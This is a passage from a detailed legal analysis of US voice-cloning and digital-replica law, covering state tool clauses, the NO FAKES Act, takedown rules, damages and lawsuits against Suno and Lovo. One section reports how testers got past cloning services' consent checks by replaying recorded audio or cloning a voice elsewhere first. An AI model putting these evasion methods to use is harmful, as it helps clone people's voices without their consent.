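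If the service offers a separate preset for each star, the singer's lawyers could avoid that problem by arguing that each preset is itself "software" or a "tool" with one function. The same argument would help the voice actor whose voice a service sells under an invented name, provided that listeners can identify the actor. It fails if customers must upload the clip themselves.

The celebrities might not need the tool clause. If the advertisement plays a star's cloned voice, the company is liable as an advertiser under Tennessee's first clause. That clause also applies if the advertisement only prints the star's name, but Utah's act probably does not, because SB 256 removed names from the definition of personal identity.

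| Service | Tennessee's tool clause | Utah's tool clause |
|---|---|---|
| A model file of one singer's voice | Covered if the supplier knows that the singer has not agreed | Probably covered, but the singer may be unable to sue |
| A general service that accepts any clip | Probably not covered, because of the word "particular" | Not covered unless the supplier intends it mainly for unauthorised copying |
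| The same service, advertised with celebrity voices | Unclear for the whole service, and more likely covered for each celebrity preset | More likely covered, because the advertising shows intent |

A service can also move from one row to another over time. Levi and colleagues note that the ELVIS Act has no rule for a tool released for general use that people come to use mainly for deepfakes. The Act's word "function" might cover such a tool. Utah's word "intended" would make it harder to cover, unless the supplier kept selling the tool because of the new demand.

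### Is a set of model weights an "algorithm"?

Weights are the values of a model's parameters. An algorithm is normally a series of steps for getting from an input to a result, and a file of weights contains no steps. Another program has to load the numbers and carry out the calculations, so a strict reader could say that the fan's file is data for an algorithm and not an algorithm.

This probably won't protect the fan, because the list also includes "software, tool, or other technology". Courts have applied section 1201 to equally abstract things. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website operator who had posted a short program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment, but held that the government could regulate what the code does. Someone who shares weights could raise the same defence, and it would fail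 for the same reason.

A better argument for the fan is that Tennessee's ELVIS Act, unlike Section 1201, does not cover a "component, or part thereof". An adapter makes no sound without the main model, so the fan could call it a mere component. But the adapter contributes only the singer's voice, so a court could easily describe producing that voice as its function.

The tool clause may not cover zero-shot cloning, in which the customer combines a general model with a clip of the singer. The model is not mainly for imitating that singer, and the clip is a recording, not a tool. Some systems save the voice as a short list of numbers, which might count as a "technology", but nobody needs to distribute the list when a clip works as well. The tool clause therefore best fits fine-tuned files. Whoever publishes a song made with zero-shot cloning can still be liable under the publication clause.

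### What cloning services check before they copy a voice

In March 2025, the US consumer group Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required customers to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice.

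The other two did more. Resemble AI required live audio instead of an upload, but NBC Miami reported that the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a specific consent statement, but an impostor could fake that by first cloning the voice on a service with weaker checks.

The test was small, covering six products and one employee's voice, and companies may have changed their checks since. The newer Turkish system that Saygili and colleagues described checks the speaker's voice before fine-tuning, but it still relies on the customer's word when copying a voice from a clip.

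Tennessee's clause gives companies little reason to improve their consent checks. It does not require any, and a company that never asks whose voice it is copying will seldom know that the person objected. Having customers tick a consent box even helps the company, since it can then point to their assurance that the person agreed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised AI platforms to have users state that they hold the necessary rights, to ban unauthorised copying in their contracts and to be careful about how they market their tools. That is sensible legal advice, but a company could follow all of it and still rely on the ticked boxes that Consumer Reports criticised.

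In some areas of law, American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, which is called wilful blindness. If Tennessee's courts applied that doctrine here, a service that removed a working consent check because it kept finding unauthorised voices would risk liability. A service that never had a check could more easily argue that it had no particular voice in mind. Consumer Reports thinks products with minimal safeguards may already break general consumer protection laws, which could put more pressure on companies than the ELVIS Act does.

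### The first lawsuits

Patterson Intellectual Property Law's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* found no judicial opinions in the ELVIS Act's first year. Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the act in 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reported that an advertising agency had hired a human tribute singer, so the case did not involve a cloning tool.

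A lawsuit by Elvis Presley's estate may be the first test of the tool clause. On 6 November 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno, which generates songs from written prompts, in a federal court in California. Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, reported that they filed nearly 50 recordings as examples. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and that it screens uploaded audio. News reports don't specify which clauses of the act the plaintiffs rely on. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, published an analysis, credited to ChatGPT-6, that lists all three, including the tool clause. This is weak evidence, but relying on all three would be a natural way to plead the case.

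If so, the word "primary" is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs. Suno makes songs in any style, and 50 recordings that sound like Presley do not show that producing his voice is its main purpose or function. The publication clause looks more promising. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the voice in the recordings "readily identifiable" as Presley's, which is the standard in the act's definition of a voice. They would still have to prove that Suno knew the use was unauthorised.

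The musicians in an earlier class action against Suno seem to recognise the difficulty. On 31 August 2026, Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle (2026), in their *Class Action Complaint*, alleged that Suno's model responds to musicians' names. In one demonstration, the words "buddy guy" alone produced a blues song whose vocals, they say, evoke the guitarist Buddy Guy. They also allege that Suno encoded musicians' identities in the weights of each new version. The section on Tennessee describes the ban on commercial use but not the tool clause. Elsewhere, the musicians mention the clause's "primary purpose and knowledge requirement" only in case they rely on it.

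Even if the musicians are right about the weights, a model trained on thousands of performers is not mainly for copying any one of them. The Presley plaintiffs have asked for a full record of Suno's training data, but records of customers' requests would be more useful for the tool clause, because they could show how much of the service's work is imitating particular singers.

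## What would the NO FAKES Act reach?

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, would forbid people to publish a digital replica without permission. It would also forbid them to supply tools that they design or market mainly for copying particular people without permission. It would not cover making a replica without publishing it, or training a model on recordings without permission. A Senate committee approved the bill in June 2026, but objections on the Senate floor have since blocked it.

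Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a law firm's note, lists four versions of the act: a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 bill would have imposed liability for producing a replica without consent as well as for publishing one. The 2025 bill dropped liability for production and added a rule on tools. The current text is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, which the Judiciary Committee reported on 24 June. The committee replaced the entire text that Senator Chris Coons had introduced a month earlier. The printed bill still puts the old text first, so it is easy to quote the wrong version.

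In a law-firm alert, Donaldson (2026) writes that people who "produce or distribute" a replica would be liable, but neither version of S. 4591 forbids producing one.

### Publishing a replica

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or appearance. California and New York use nearly the same test. A human impressionist's recording would not qualify, though it might under Tennessee's law. The definition applies only if the person did not perform in the recording, image, video or transmission, or if someone altered the "fundamental character" of a real performance. It excludes remixing and remastering done with the copyright holder's agreement.

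Clause (c)(2)(A) covers anyone who displays, distributes, transmits or otherwise makes a replica available to the public without the right holder's permission. The right holder is the person copied, or someone who has acquired the right by licence or inheritance. The clause requires neither a sale nor deception, so it would cover a fan who shares a song in a singer's cloned voice for free.

The Copyright Office recommended the same approach in its 2024 study, because it thought the injury came when a replica reached other people. It also advised Congress not to limit the law to commercial uses, because the harm is often personal. A ban on making replicas would cover a teenager who clones a singer's voice at home and plays it to nobody, and enforcing it would mean finding out what people do on their own computers. But a rule about publication applies only once the damage may already have begun.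 Someone who makes a humiliating fake of a colleague and shows it to one friend has probably not made it available to the public.

The committee's amendment made the focus on use clearer. The introduced bill had exceptions for replicas "produced or used" in news or satire, and the amendment cut "produced or". The committee also replaced "unauthorized digital replica" in most places with wording about a replica whose use is unauthorised. Suppose an actor licenses a replica for one film and the studio puts it in another. Under the old wording, the studio could have argued that the replica itself was authorised. Under the new wording, it would need permission for the second film.

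### Three tests for a tool

Clause (c)(2)(B) forbids people to supply certain products and services to the public. Its tests closely follow those that Congress wrote in 1998 for devices that break digital locks. A tool needs to meet only one of them:

- **Design.** Its maker primarily designed it to produce replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people without authorisation.
- **Use.** It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that.
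- **Marketing.** The supplier promotes it as a tool designed for that, or knows that a partner is doing so.

The fan's model file of one singer's voice would meet the design test and probably the use test as well. A general service that copies any voice from a clip would usually meet neither, because its maker did not design it to copy anyone in particular.

The marketing test matters most for a general service that advertises itself with celebrity voices. Tennessee and Utah have no such test. The federal wording also covers "individual or individuals", so a supplier could not argue that a tool offering fifty stars does not copy "a particular" one. The supplier could still object that it never advertised the voices as unauthorised. A court would probably require only that the voices were unauthorised, not that the advertisement said so, because hardly any company would say so.

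The use test could also cover a tool whose use changes over time. If customers came to use a research model almost entirely to imitate three named singers, its maker's innocent intentions would not be enough to keep it outside the test. The test would not cover a tool whose customers each clone a different person, thousands in all, unless a court read "specifically identified" very loosely.

A harder case is a voice actor whose voice a service sells under an invented name. The service knows whose voice it copied, but its customers do not, and the bill does not settle whose identification counts. Treating each preset voice as a separate product would help the actor. The actor could more easily challenge the service for playing a sample of the voice on its public website, because that is publication.

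To be liable, a supplier must also have actual knowledge that its product meets one of the tests, or willfully avoid knowing it. This is less of an obstacle than in Tennessee, because a company normally knows what it designed and how it advertises.

### The safe harbor for every other tool

Under clause (d)(1)(A), a supplier whose product meets none of the three tests is not liable, directly or indirectly, for replicas that other people publish with it. The clause has no exception for a supplier who knows about the misuse. A general cloning service could therefore remain protected even after many singers reported misuse, as long as its design, its marketing and most of its commercial use stayed general.

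The safe harbor covers supplying a tool but not publishing replicas, so a service with a public gallery of customers' clips could be liable for the gallery. It also covers only liability under the federal bill. If the bill had been law when Elvis Presley's estate sued the song generator Suno, Suno could have used the safe harbor against a federal claim over its users' songs, but not against the claims under Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

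The safe harbor answers some of the criticism of the tool clause. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, by the free-speech group FIRE, warns that the clause in the 2025 bill could trap open-source developers whose models sometimes produce a voice or face that resembles a real person. A model that does so only sometimes would not meet the design test. Inserra's *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026), a critique from the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, describes the bill as outlawing any tool capable of making a replica, but the safe harbor rules that out.

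Inserra's other example is stronger. He imagines a person in an old photograph sending a complaint to shut down an app that animates such pictures. The app should be lawful, since nobody built it to copy specifically identified people. But the bill allows complaints about tools as well as replicas, and an app store may find it safer to remove the app than to defend it. The bill penalizes complaints that make false statements about replicas, exceptions or the sender's authority, but read literally, it does not penalize a false statement that a tool meets one of the three tests.

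### No rule on training data

The bill does not address training data. A developer could train a speech model on a narrator's entire audiobook catalogue without permission, and the narrator would have no claim under S. 4591 until someone published a replica or supplied a tool the bill prohibits. The narrator's position would be the same if the model had never been trained on the audiobooks and a customer had instead uploaded a ten-second clip to clone the voice.

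Training could still matter as evidence. If a developer fine-tuned a model only on one singer's recordings, that would help prove what the model was for. Separate federal bills address training data directly.

### How a takedown would work

The bill's takedown system resembles the one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which websites remove material after copyright complaints. Sites that mostly show the public what users upload would have to register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints, as would some music services. App stores, search engines, cloud storage companies and others could choose to register. A takedown would then go through these steps:

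1. **Notice.** The person copied, or a representative, sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the person and the material. The sender states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. Only a representative has to swear, under penalty of perjury, to having authority to act.
2. **Removal.** The service removes the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides. The bill sets no deadline in hours.
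3. **Matching.** Upload sites, and music services for user-uploaded recordings, also remove later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the removed material.
4. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can dispute the removal by signing a statement in person before a notary. It must explain, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. The uploader must also give an address and telephone number and accept the authority of a federal court.
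5. **Waiting period.** If the service chooses to restore the material, it sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. If the complainant sues, the service must take the material down or keep it down.

Suppose a comedian posts a sketch with a senator's cloned voice, and the site removes it on 3 March after a complaint. The comedian has a counter-notice notarized, and the site receives it on 6 March. The site can restore the sketch on 20 March at the earliest. If the senator sues on 19 March, the sketch stays down, and even without a lawsuit the site may decide never to restore it. The counter-notice would also give the senator the comedian's address.

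Manatt calls the counter-notice the most significant change in the 2026 bill, because earlier versions gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal. The counter-notice is still harder to use than the DMCA's, which accepts an electronic signature and does not require a notary. The DMCA also gives services a reason to restore material, since it protects them from a lawsuit by the uploader if they do.

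### What the fingerprint rule requires

The bill's matching rule is much narrower than critics have described. A fingerprint must be unique to "a specific piece of material", so that a match with a different piece is effectively impossible. A new song in the same cloned voice, for example, would not match. The rule also does not cover copies that users uploaded before the service processed the notice, so each of those would need its own complaint. The digital-rights group EFF, however, wrote that platforms would essentially need filters for anything that might be a digital replica, and Inserra described broad filters for all current and future content containing the replica.

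The bill's example of a fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different code. A service may choose a technique that tolerates small changes, but if it uses plain hashes, anyone could evade the rule by trimming half a second from the clip. The rule is therefore more likely to miss altered copies than to remove unrelated speech, though services worried about damages might still filter more widely than required.

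### What a violation would cost

A successful plaintiff would receive the sum in the table or the actual damages plus the defendant's profits, whichever was greater.

| Defendant | For publishing a replica | For supplying a forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
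| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

If every viewing counts as a display or transmission, a clip on a careless site could reach the $750,000 cap within minutes, since 150 displays at $5,000 each are enough. The fan who uploaded the clip would owe $5,000 however many people heard it, unless the singer could prove larger losses.

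A service that removes the material after a valid notice, and meets the other conditions, owes nothing. Inserra cites a calculation by a technology trade association that about 1,300 uploads could cost one service more than $1 billion. That is correct at $750,000 each, but that rate applies only to a service that made no good-faith effort to comply. At the $25,000 rate, reaching $1 billion would take 40,000 works.

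The bill also limits a registered service's liability to actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believed the material was not a digital replica. This partial defence does not cover a reasonable belief that a clip is satire or news. In June 2026, EFF criticised the lack of protection for such judgments and warned that a wrong guess could cost $750,000 per work. A service that had carefully reviewed the clip could argue for the $25,000 rate because it had tried in good faith to follow the rules. But the bill does not settle whether a service can refuse a valid notice in good faith, and few companies would want to litigate the question.

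Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations. A winning plaintiff would always recover reasonable lawyers' fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith.

### Knowledge, labels and coincidence

An online service becomes liable for what other people post only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or willfully avoids receiving one. Anyone else is liable only if they have actual knowledge that the material is a replica and that its use is unauthorised, or willfully avoid that knowledge. They are also not liable if they remove the material as soon as feasible after learning of the violation.

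In the voice actor's case, the furniture shop owes nothing for an honest mistake if it withdraws the advertisement when the actor writes to complain. If it keeps running the advertisement, it is liable.

The bill rules out any defence based on a disclaimer that the use was unauthorised or that the material came from AI, so an "AI voice" label would not defeat a claim, though it may do so under Washington State law. A label might still help a filmmaker keep the bill's exception for documentaries and biographical works, which does not apply if the work creates a false impression that the person really took part.

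The committee added an exception for "purely coincidental" resemblance. It applies only if the person resembled has not achieved public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A disclaimer is not evidence of coincidence. Suppose a company designs a synthetic voice by blending many speakers, and a schoolteacher happens to sound just like it. The company would not be liable to the teacher for publishing recordings in that voice. A famous singer could still sue, but the company would be liable only if it knew, or avoided knowing, that the voice was a replica of the singer's.

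If the training set had included the teacher's recordings, the teacher's lawyers would argue that the resemblance was not purely coincidental. The company would answer that one voice among thousands had no noticeable effect. A court might then have to examine the training set, even though training on the recordings was not itself a violation.

The bill would also count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so websites could not use Section 230's protection against a NO FAKES claim. For the new federal right, the bill's takedown safe harbor would replace that protection. Inserra objects that losing Section 230 protection would revive websites' incentive to remove too much content, an incentive Section 230 was meant to eliminate. The bill would not resolve the disagreement among appeals courts over Section 230 and state publicity rights.

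### Which state laws would survive

Under the preemption clause, the federal right would displace state claims over digital replicas "in an expressive work", a term the bill does not define. Films, songs and stories are presumably expressive works. Most advertisements probably are not, although an advertiser with a short comic film might argue otherwise. The clause then saves several kinds of state claim:

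- claims about digital replicas under statutes or court-made law in existence on 2 January 2025;
- claims about tools capable of producing replicas, if the law existed on that date;
- claims under state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date.

The cut-off is probably no accident, since the Illinois rules and California's law on dead performers had both taken effect the day before.

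| State law | When it took effect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | July 2024 | Survives, including the tool clause |
| Illinois's publication rule | 1 January 2025 | Survives by a day |
| California's rule on dead performers | 1 January 2025 | Survives by a day |
| Utah's wider rule on published content | May 2026 | Displaced for expressive works |
| New York's amended rule on dead performers | December 2025 | Displaced for films and recordings, at least in part |
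| Recent laws on advertising and products in Arkansas, Montana, Washington and California | 2025 to 2027 | Mostly survive, because they rarely concern expressive works |

New York's law would be the hardest to sort out. By the cut-off date of 2 January 2025, the state already protected dead performers in films, but only against deceptive uses. It removed that condition in December 2025. If the Act's saving clause covers the statute, the heirs keep the stronger version. If it covers the claim only as it stood on the cut-off date, they would be left with the narrower rule, which New York has since repealed.

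It is also uncertain whether Utah's tool clause, which dates from May 2025, would survive. The federal right may not displace it, because a cloning tool is not an expressive work. But Congress would have little need to preserve the older tool laws unless it expected to displace the newer ones.

The NO FAKES Act would not create a uniform national rule. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor, called the bill a critical part of "one set of rules for AI", while NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that it "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". NetChoice is right, because under the bill's text a platform would have to follow the federal rule while still facing claims under Tennessee and Illinois law. A state that waited until 2026 to legislate would also have less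 freedom than one that acted in 2024. The Copyright Office had recommended a simpler rule, a federal minimum that states could add to.

### The dispute over free speech

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news and sports reporting if the replica is relevant to the story. It also exempts fleeting uses, documentary and biographical portrayals that do not pass for authentic recordings, and "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody if the use is "consistent with the public interest". None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

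Critics mainly object that the list is closed. The First Amendment does not require speech to be bona fide or in the public interest, and a realistic replica could be lawful speech without fitting any of the categories. Inserra gives an example from the committee meeting, where Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, reportedly argued that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". Manatt lists Balint as a co-sponsor of the House version. If Inserra's account is accurate, at least one sponsor expects the bill to restrict political advertising, which receives some of the strongest First Amendment protection. The Copyright Office had preferred a flexible balancing test to fixed categories, partly to avoid covering too much speech. That test would adapt better to unusual cases, but uploaders and platforms would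 find it harder to know in advance what was allowed.

FIRE gives the example of a teacher who shows a fourth-grade class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy and loses the documentary exception because the video looks too real. The 2026 bill largely addresses this example by excluding accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they act without a commercial purpose. A history enthusiast who posted the same video online would still lose the exception.

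Reagan died more than twenty years ago, but the right might still apply. The right lasts ten years after death, and heirs who show authorised public use can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years. The committee's amendment counts the commercial availability of a film or recording as such use. It also lets the heirs of people who died more than ten years ago register within 90 days of the law taking effect. Since most film stars' work stays on sale, their heirs could probably renew until the limit.

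Other objections concern the takedown system. A letter against the bill from EFF and nine other groups, including FIRE and the American Civil Liberties Union, warned that platforms would remove material before checking whether complaints were valid. Inserra cites DMCA studies in which 5 to 70 percent of complaints were false or improper. That range is too wide to predict much about a new law, but even 5 percent would mean many wrongful removals on a large platform. A complainant could also get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's review, to identify an anonymous uploader.

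S. 4591's penalties for bad-faith complaints are stronger than the DMCA's, which have no minimum, though EFF considers them too weak. A sender who fails to consider in good faith whether an exception applies owes at least $25,000 per notice. But an uploader who makes the equivalent mistake in a counter-notice faces the same penalty, which is more likely to deter an amateur comedian than a film studio.

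EFF also argues that the bill could hurt the people it is supposed to protect, because it creates a property right that they can sign away. The coalition letter gives the example of a background actor who signs a release on set and loses control of their own face for years. But the bill prevents a living person from transferring the right outright, and a licence must be signed, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. Those limits do not apply to licences under a union agreement that covers digital replicas. Ten years is still a long time for a performer with little bargaining power, and uses authorised under the licence can continue after it ends.

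The sponsors reply that the exceptions and the counter-notice already protect speech. Coons told the committee that the bill was a "real compromise" after long discussions with those affected, Roll Call reported. TikTok and YouTube support the bill, although they would have to run the takedown system. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures in favour. Blackburn has presented the bill mainly as a way to stop scams, but fraud is already illegal, and a law aimed only at scams could have required proof of deception. The sponsors chose a broader rule because a performer can lose work to a clone that everyone knows is fake.

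### The votes and objections in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Donaldson describes the vote as unanimous, but Roll Call reported that Senators Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about speech.

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects, and Cruz did. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reported that he asked whether the bill could cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from sites such as The Onion. The satire exception should protect The Onion in court, but it would not stop a platform from removing a fake video in one of its articles after a complaint.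 Trump's images are harder to classify, because a realistic image that flatters or attacks someone is not necessarily satire.

Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and committee work. Cruz said he was willing to work with Blackburn on it. A further objection followed on 17 November. Senate leaders can still schedule an ordinary vote after an objection, but that takes floor time. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

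### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In his defence, Cruz pointed to a law of his own, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media and similar sites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. That bill had also failed to pass by unanimous consent in 2024, when Senator Cory Booker objected, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*.

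Like NO FAKES, the TAKE IT DOWN Act regulates outputs by requiring removal, but it is much narrower. It covers only intimate images, which there is seldom a satirical or journalistic reason to publish, and it creates no property right that anyone can license or inherit. Prosecutors enforce its criminal ban and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, whereas under NO FAKES the person copied would sue. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no rule on tools. Its takedown system has drawn some of the same criticism as NO FAKES, and EFF considers it a threat to free expression, privacy and due process.

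The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover voices on their own. The voice actor could not use it against the shop's advertisement or the insurer's telephone agent, and a singer could not use it against a stranger's song that contained a clone of the singer's voice.

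## Does any law control the recordings used to train a model?

No US law gives people a general right to stop a developer from training a model on recordings of their voices. The closest is Illinois's biometric privacy act, which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, but courts have not yet decided whether training a speech model involves collecting one. Copyright can help the owner of a recording, who is often not the speaker. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on performers' contracts, but these cover replicas, not training.

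### Contracts that sign away a replica

Performers often sign whatever form the employer supplies. Three states now refuse to enforce one kind of clause in such a form, and they use very similar wording. The Illinois law, House Bill 4762, took effect on 9 August 2024. California's Assembly Bill 2602 and section 5-302 of New York's General Obligations Law both took effect on 1 January 2025. A clause is unenforceable if it meets three conditions:

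- It lets the other side create and use a digital replica in place of work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It gives no reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement covers digital replicas.

A clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three conditions, so a narrator without a lawyer or a union can still sign away the rights to a replica if the contract describes its uses. "To narrate the publisher's existing list of 400 novels" would probably be specific enough. California also enforces a vague clause if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording.

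Suppose the voice actor's contract had one clause letting the publisher create a replica of the actor's voice and use it for any purpose, and another letting it use the recordings to develop speech technology, including by training models. An actor who had no lawyer or union can escape the replica clause. The training clause still binds the actor, because the publisher can train a general model on thousands of voices without creating a replica of anyone. The result might be different if the publisher fine-tuned a model on this actor alone, because that training would create the replica.

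These laws remove the publisher's defence that the performer agreed, but the performer still needs another law to sue under, such as a publicity statute. They don't affect a developer that copied the audiobooks from the internet, because that developer has no contract with the performer.

New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since 19 June 2025, requires agencies that manage fashion models, and brands that hire those models, to get a model's clear written consent before creating or using a digital replica. The consent must state the scope, purpose, pay and duration. Because the act covers creation as well as use, a brand needs a fashion model's consent before it fine-tunes an image model on her photographs alone. It would not need her consent under this act to add the same photographs to the training set of a general image model, which is not a replica of her. The act also doesn't bind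 AI developers who neither manage nor hire fashion models.

### The promises in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

A performer who wants to restrict training can ask for a promise, as the two actors who sued the voice company Lovo did. They say Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee contacted one of them, Linnea Sage, on the freelance marketplace Fiverr in October 2019, using the name "tomlsg". When she asked what the recordings were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. In May 2020, by the actors' account, a Lovo employee with an anonymous account told the other, Paul Lehrman, that his recordings were for academic research only.

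On 11 July 2023 the actors heard a podcast episode with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped to produce it, confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo answered that its use of the recordings was "fully permissioned" and that the two voices hardly sold. But the actors allege that Lehrman's clone was the software's default voice.

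In a July 2025 opinion that let part of the case continue, Oetken held that the chat messages could be binding contracts, although Lovo's people had not used their real names. The messages also mattered for copyright. Fiverr's terms let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever and for any purpose except advertising, which Lovo argued permitted training. Oetken found it plausible that the promises in the chats had overridden the terms. An actor who sold recordings on Fiverr without asking questions may therefore have licensed them for training without realising it.

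Oetken dismissed the training claim for lack of detail but thought the actors might easily fix it. He did not decide whether training would be fair use, the copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. Lovo had raised the defence in a single sentence. Oetken noted that a California judge had recently called training a chatbot on books "exceedingly transformative", which favours fair use.

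He wrote that the actors were in effect asking for copyright in "voices qua voices". He refused to let them amend their claim over the cloned voices, so his ruling on it was final for this lawsuit. He noted that a clone that exactly reproduced an original recording, words included, might be a different matter. He also rejected their federal trademark claims, because a voice actor's voice is mainly the service that clients buy, not a brand that identifies the supplier. If it counted as a brand, the actors could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them.

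One surviving claim concerned Lovo's promise that subscribers would have full commercial rights to the voices. Oetken held that this promise could mislead them, since a subscriber who used a voice commercially in New York without the actor's written consent might also be liable. The furniture shop in the voice actor's case could face the same liability.

### The second attempt at the training claim

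The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025. They had not seen Lovo's software, so they relied partly on general knowledge of how speech models work, which Oetken had said they could do. A brief from their law firm, Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), sets out the process they allege:

1. Lovo converted the recordings into spectrograms, which show how the energy at each frequency changes over time.
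2. It trained its main model on spectrograms from many speakers, so that the model learned how written words correspond to speech.
3. It created a separate neural network for each actor's voice.
4. During training, the software adjusted the parameters until the output sounded like the real speaker. This meant copying the recordings hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.
5. Whenever Lovo updated the model or the voices, it processed the original recordings again.

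The actors argue that a spectrogram that captures every aspect of a recording is a copy of it, just as a digital transfer of a tape is a copy. This avoids the rule in section 114(b) that anyone may imitate a recording, because the claim is about copies Lovo made inside its computers, not how the clones sound.

Lovo answered that any copying was too slight to matter, and that it was fair use. The actors replied that it was not fair use, because Lovo had the same purpose as they did, to produce commercial voice recordings, and customers now use the clones instead of hiring them. But copyright law allows imitation, so Lovo could say that work lost to a lawful imitation is not a harm that copyright protects against. Two California judges disagreed about a similar point in June 2025. Both found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, but Judge Vince Chhabria, whom the actors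 quoted, thought that a flood of competing AI works could defeat a fair use defence in other cases, and Judge William Alsup did not.

Oetken never ruled on the new claim. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the company filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, and Oetken paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on whether to dismiss the claim. The company estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, Bloomberg Law reported, so it evidently put little or no value on the actors' claims. Even if the actors won on every claim, they might now recover little money.

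Record companies are in a better position than most voice actors because they own recordings and can afford long lawsuits. They can also object to how a developer obtained its training material, regardless of what it did with that material afterwards. In April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony Music pursue a claim that the music generator Udio had bypassed YouTube's protections against downloading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026).

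### When a voice becomes a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. It applies regardless of who owns a recording. Before collecting any of this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it.

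A person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving financial loss. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that collects the same person's data repeatedly by the same method owes that person only one award. In a class action, 10,000 Illinois speakers could still recover between $10 million and $50 million.

In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine related suits against Adobe, Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. They allege that the companies extracted voiceprints from publicly available recordings and built voice products without notice or consent, violating Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). They also bring publicity, consumer protection and unjust enrichment claims. Their lawyer, Ross Kimbarovsky, said the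 companies knew "exactly how to build consent systems that comply with BIPA", Capitol News Illinois reported.

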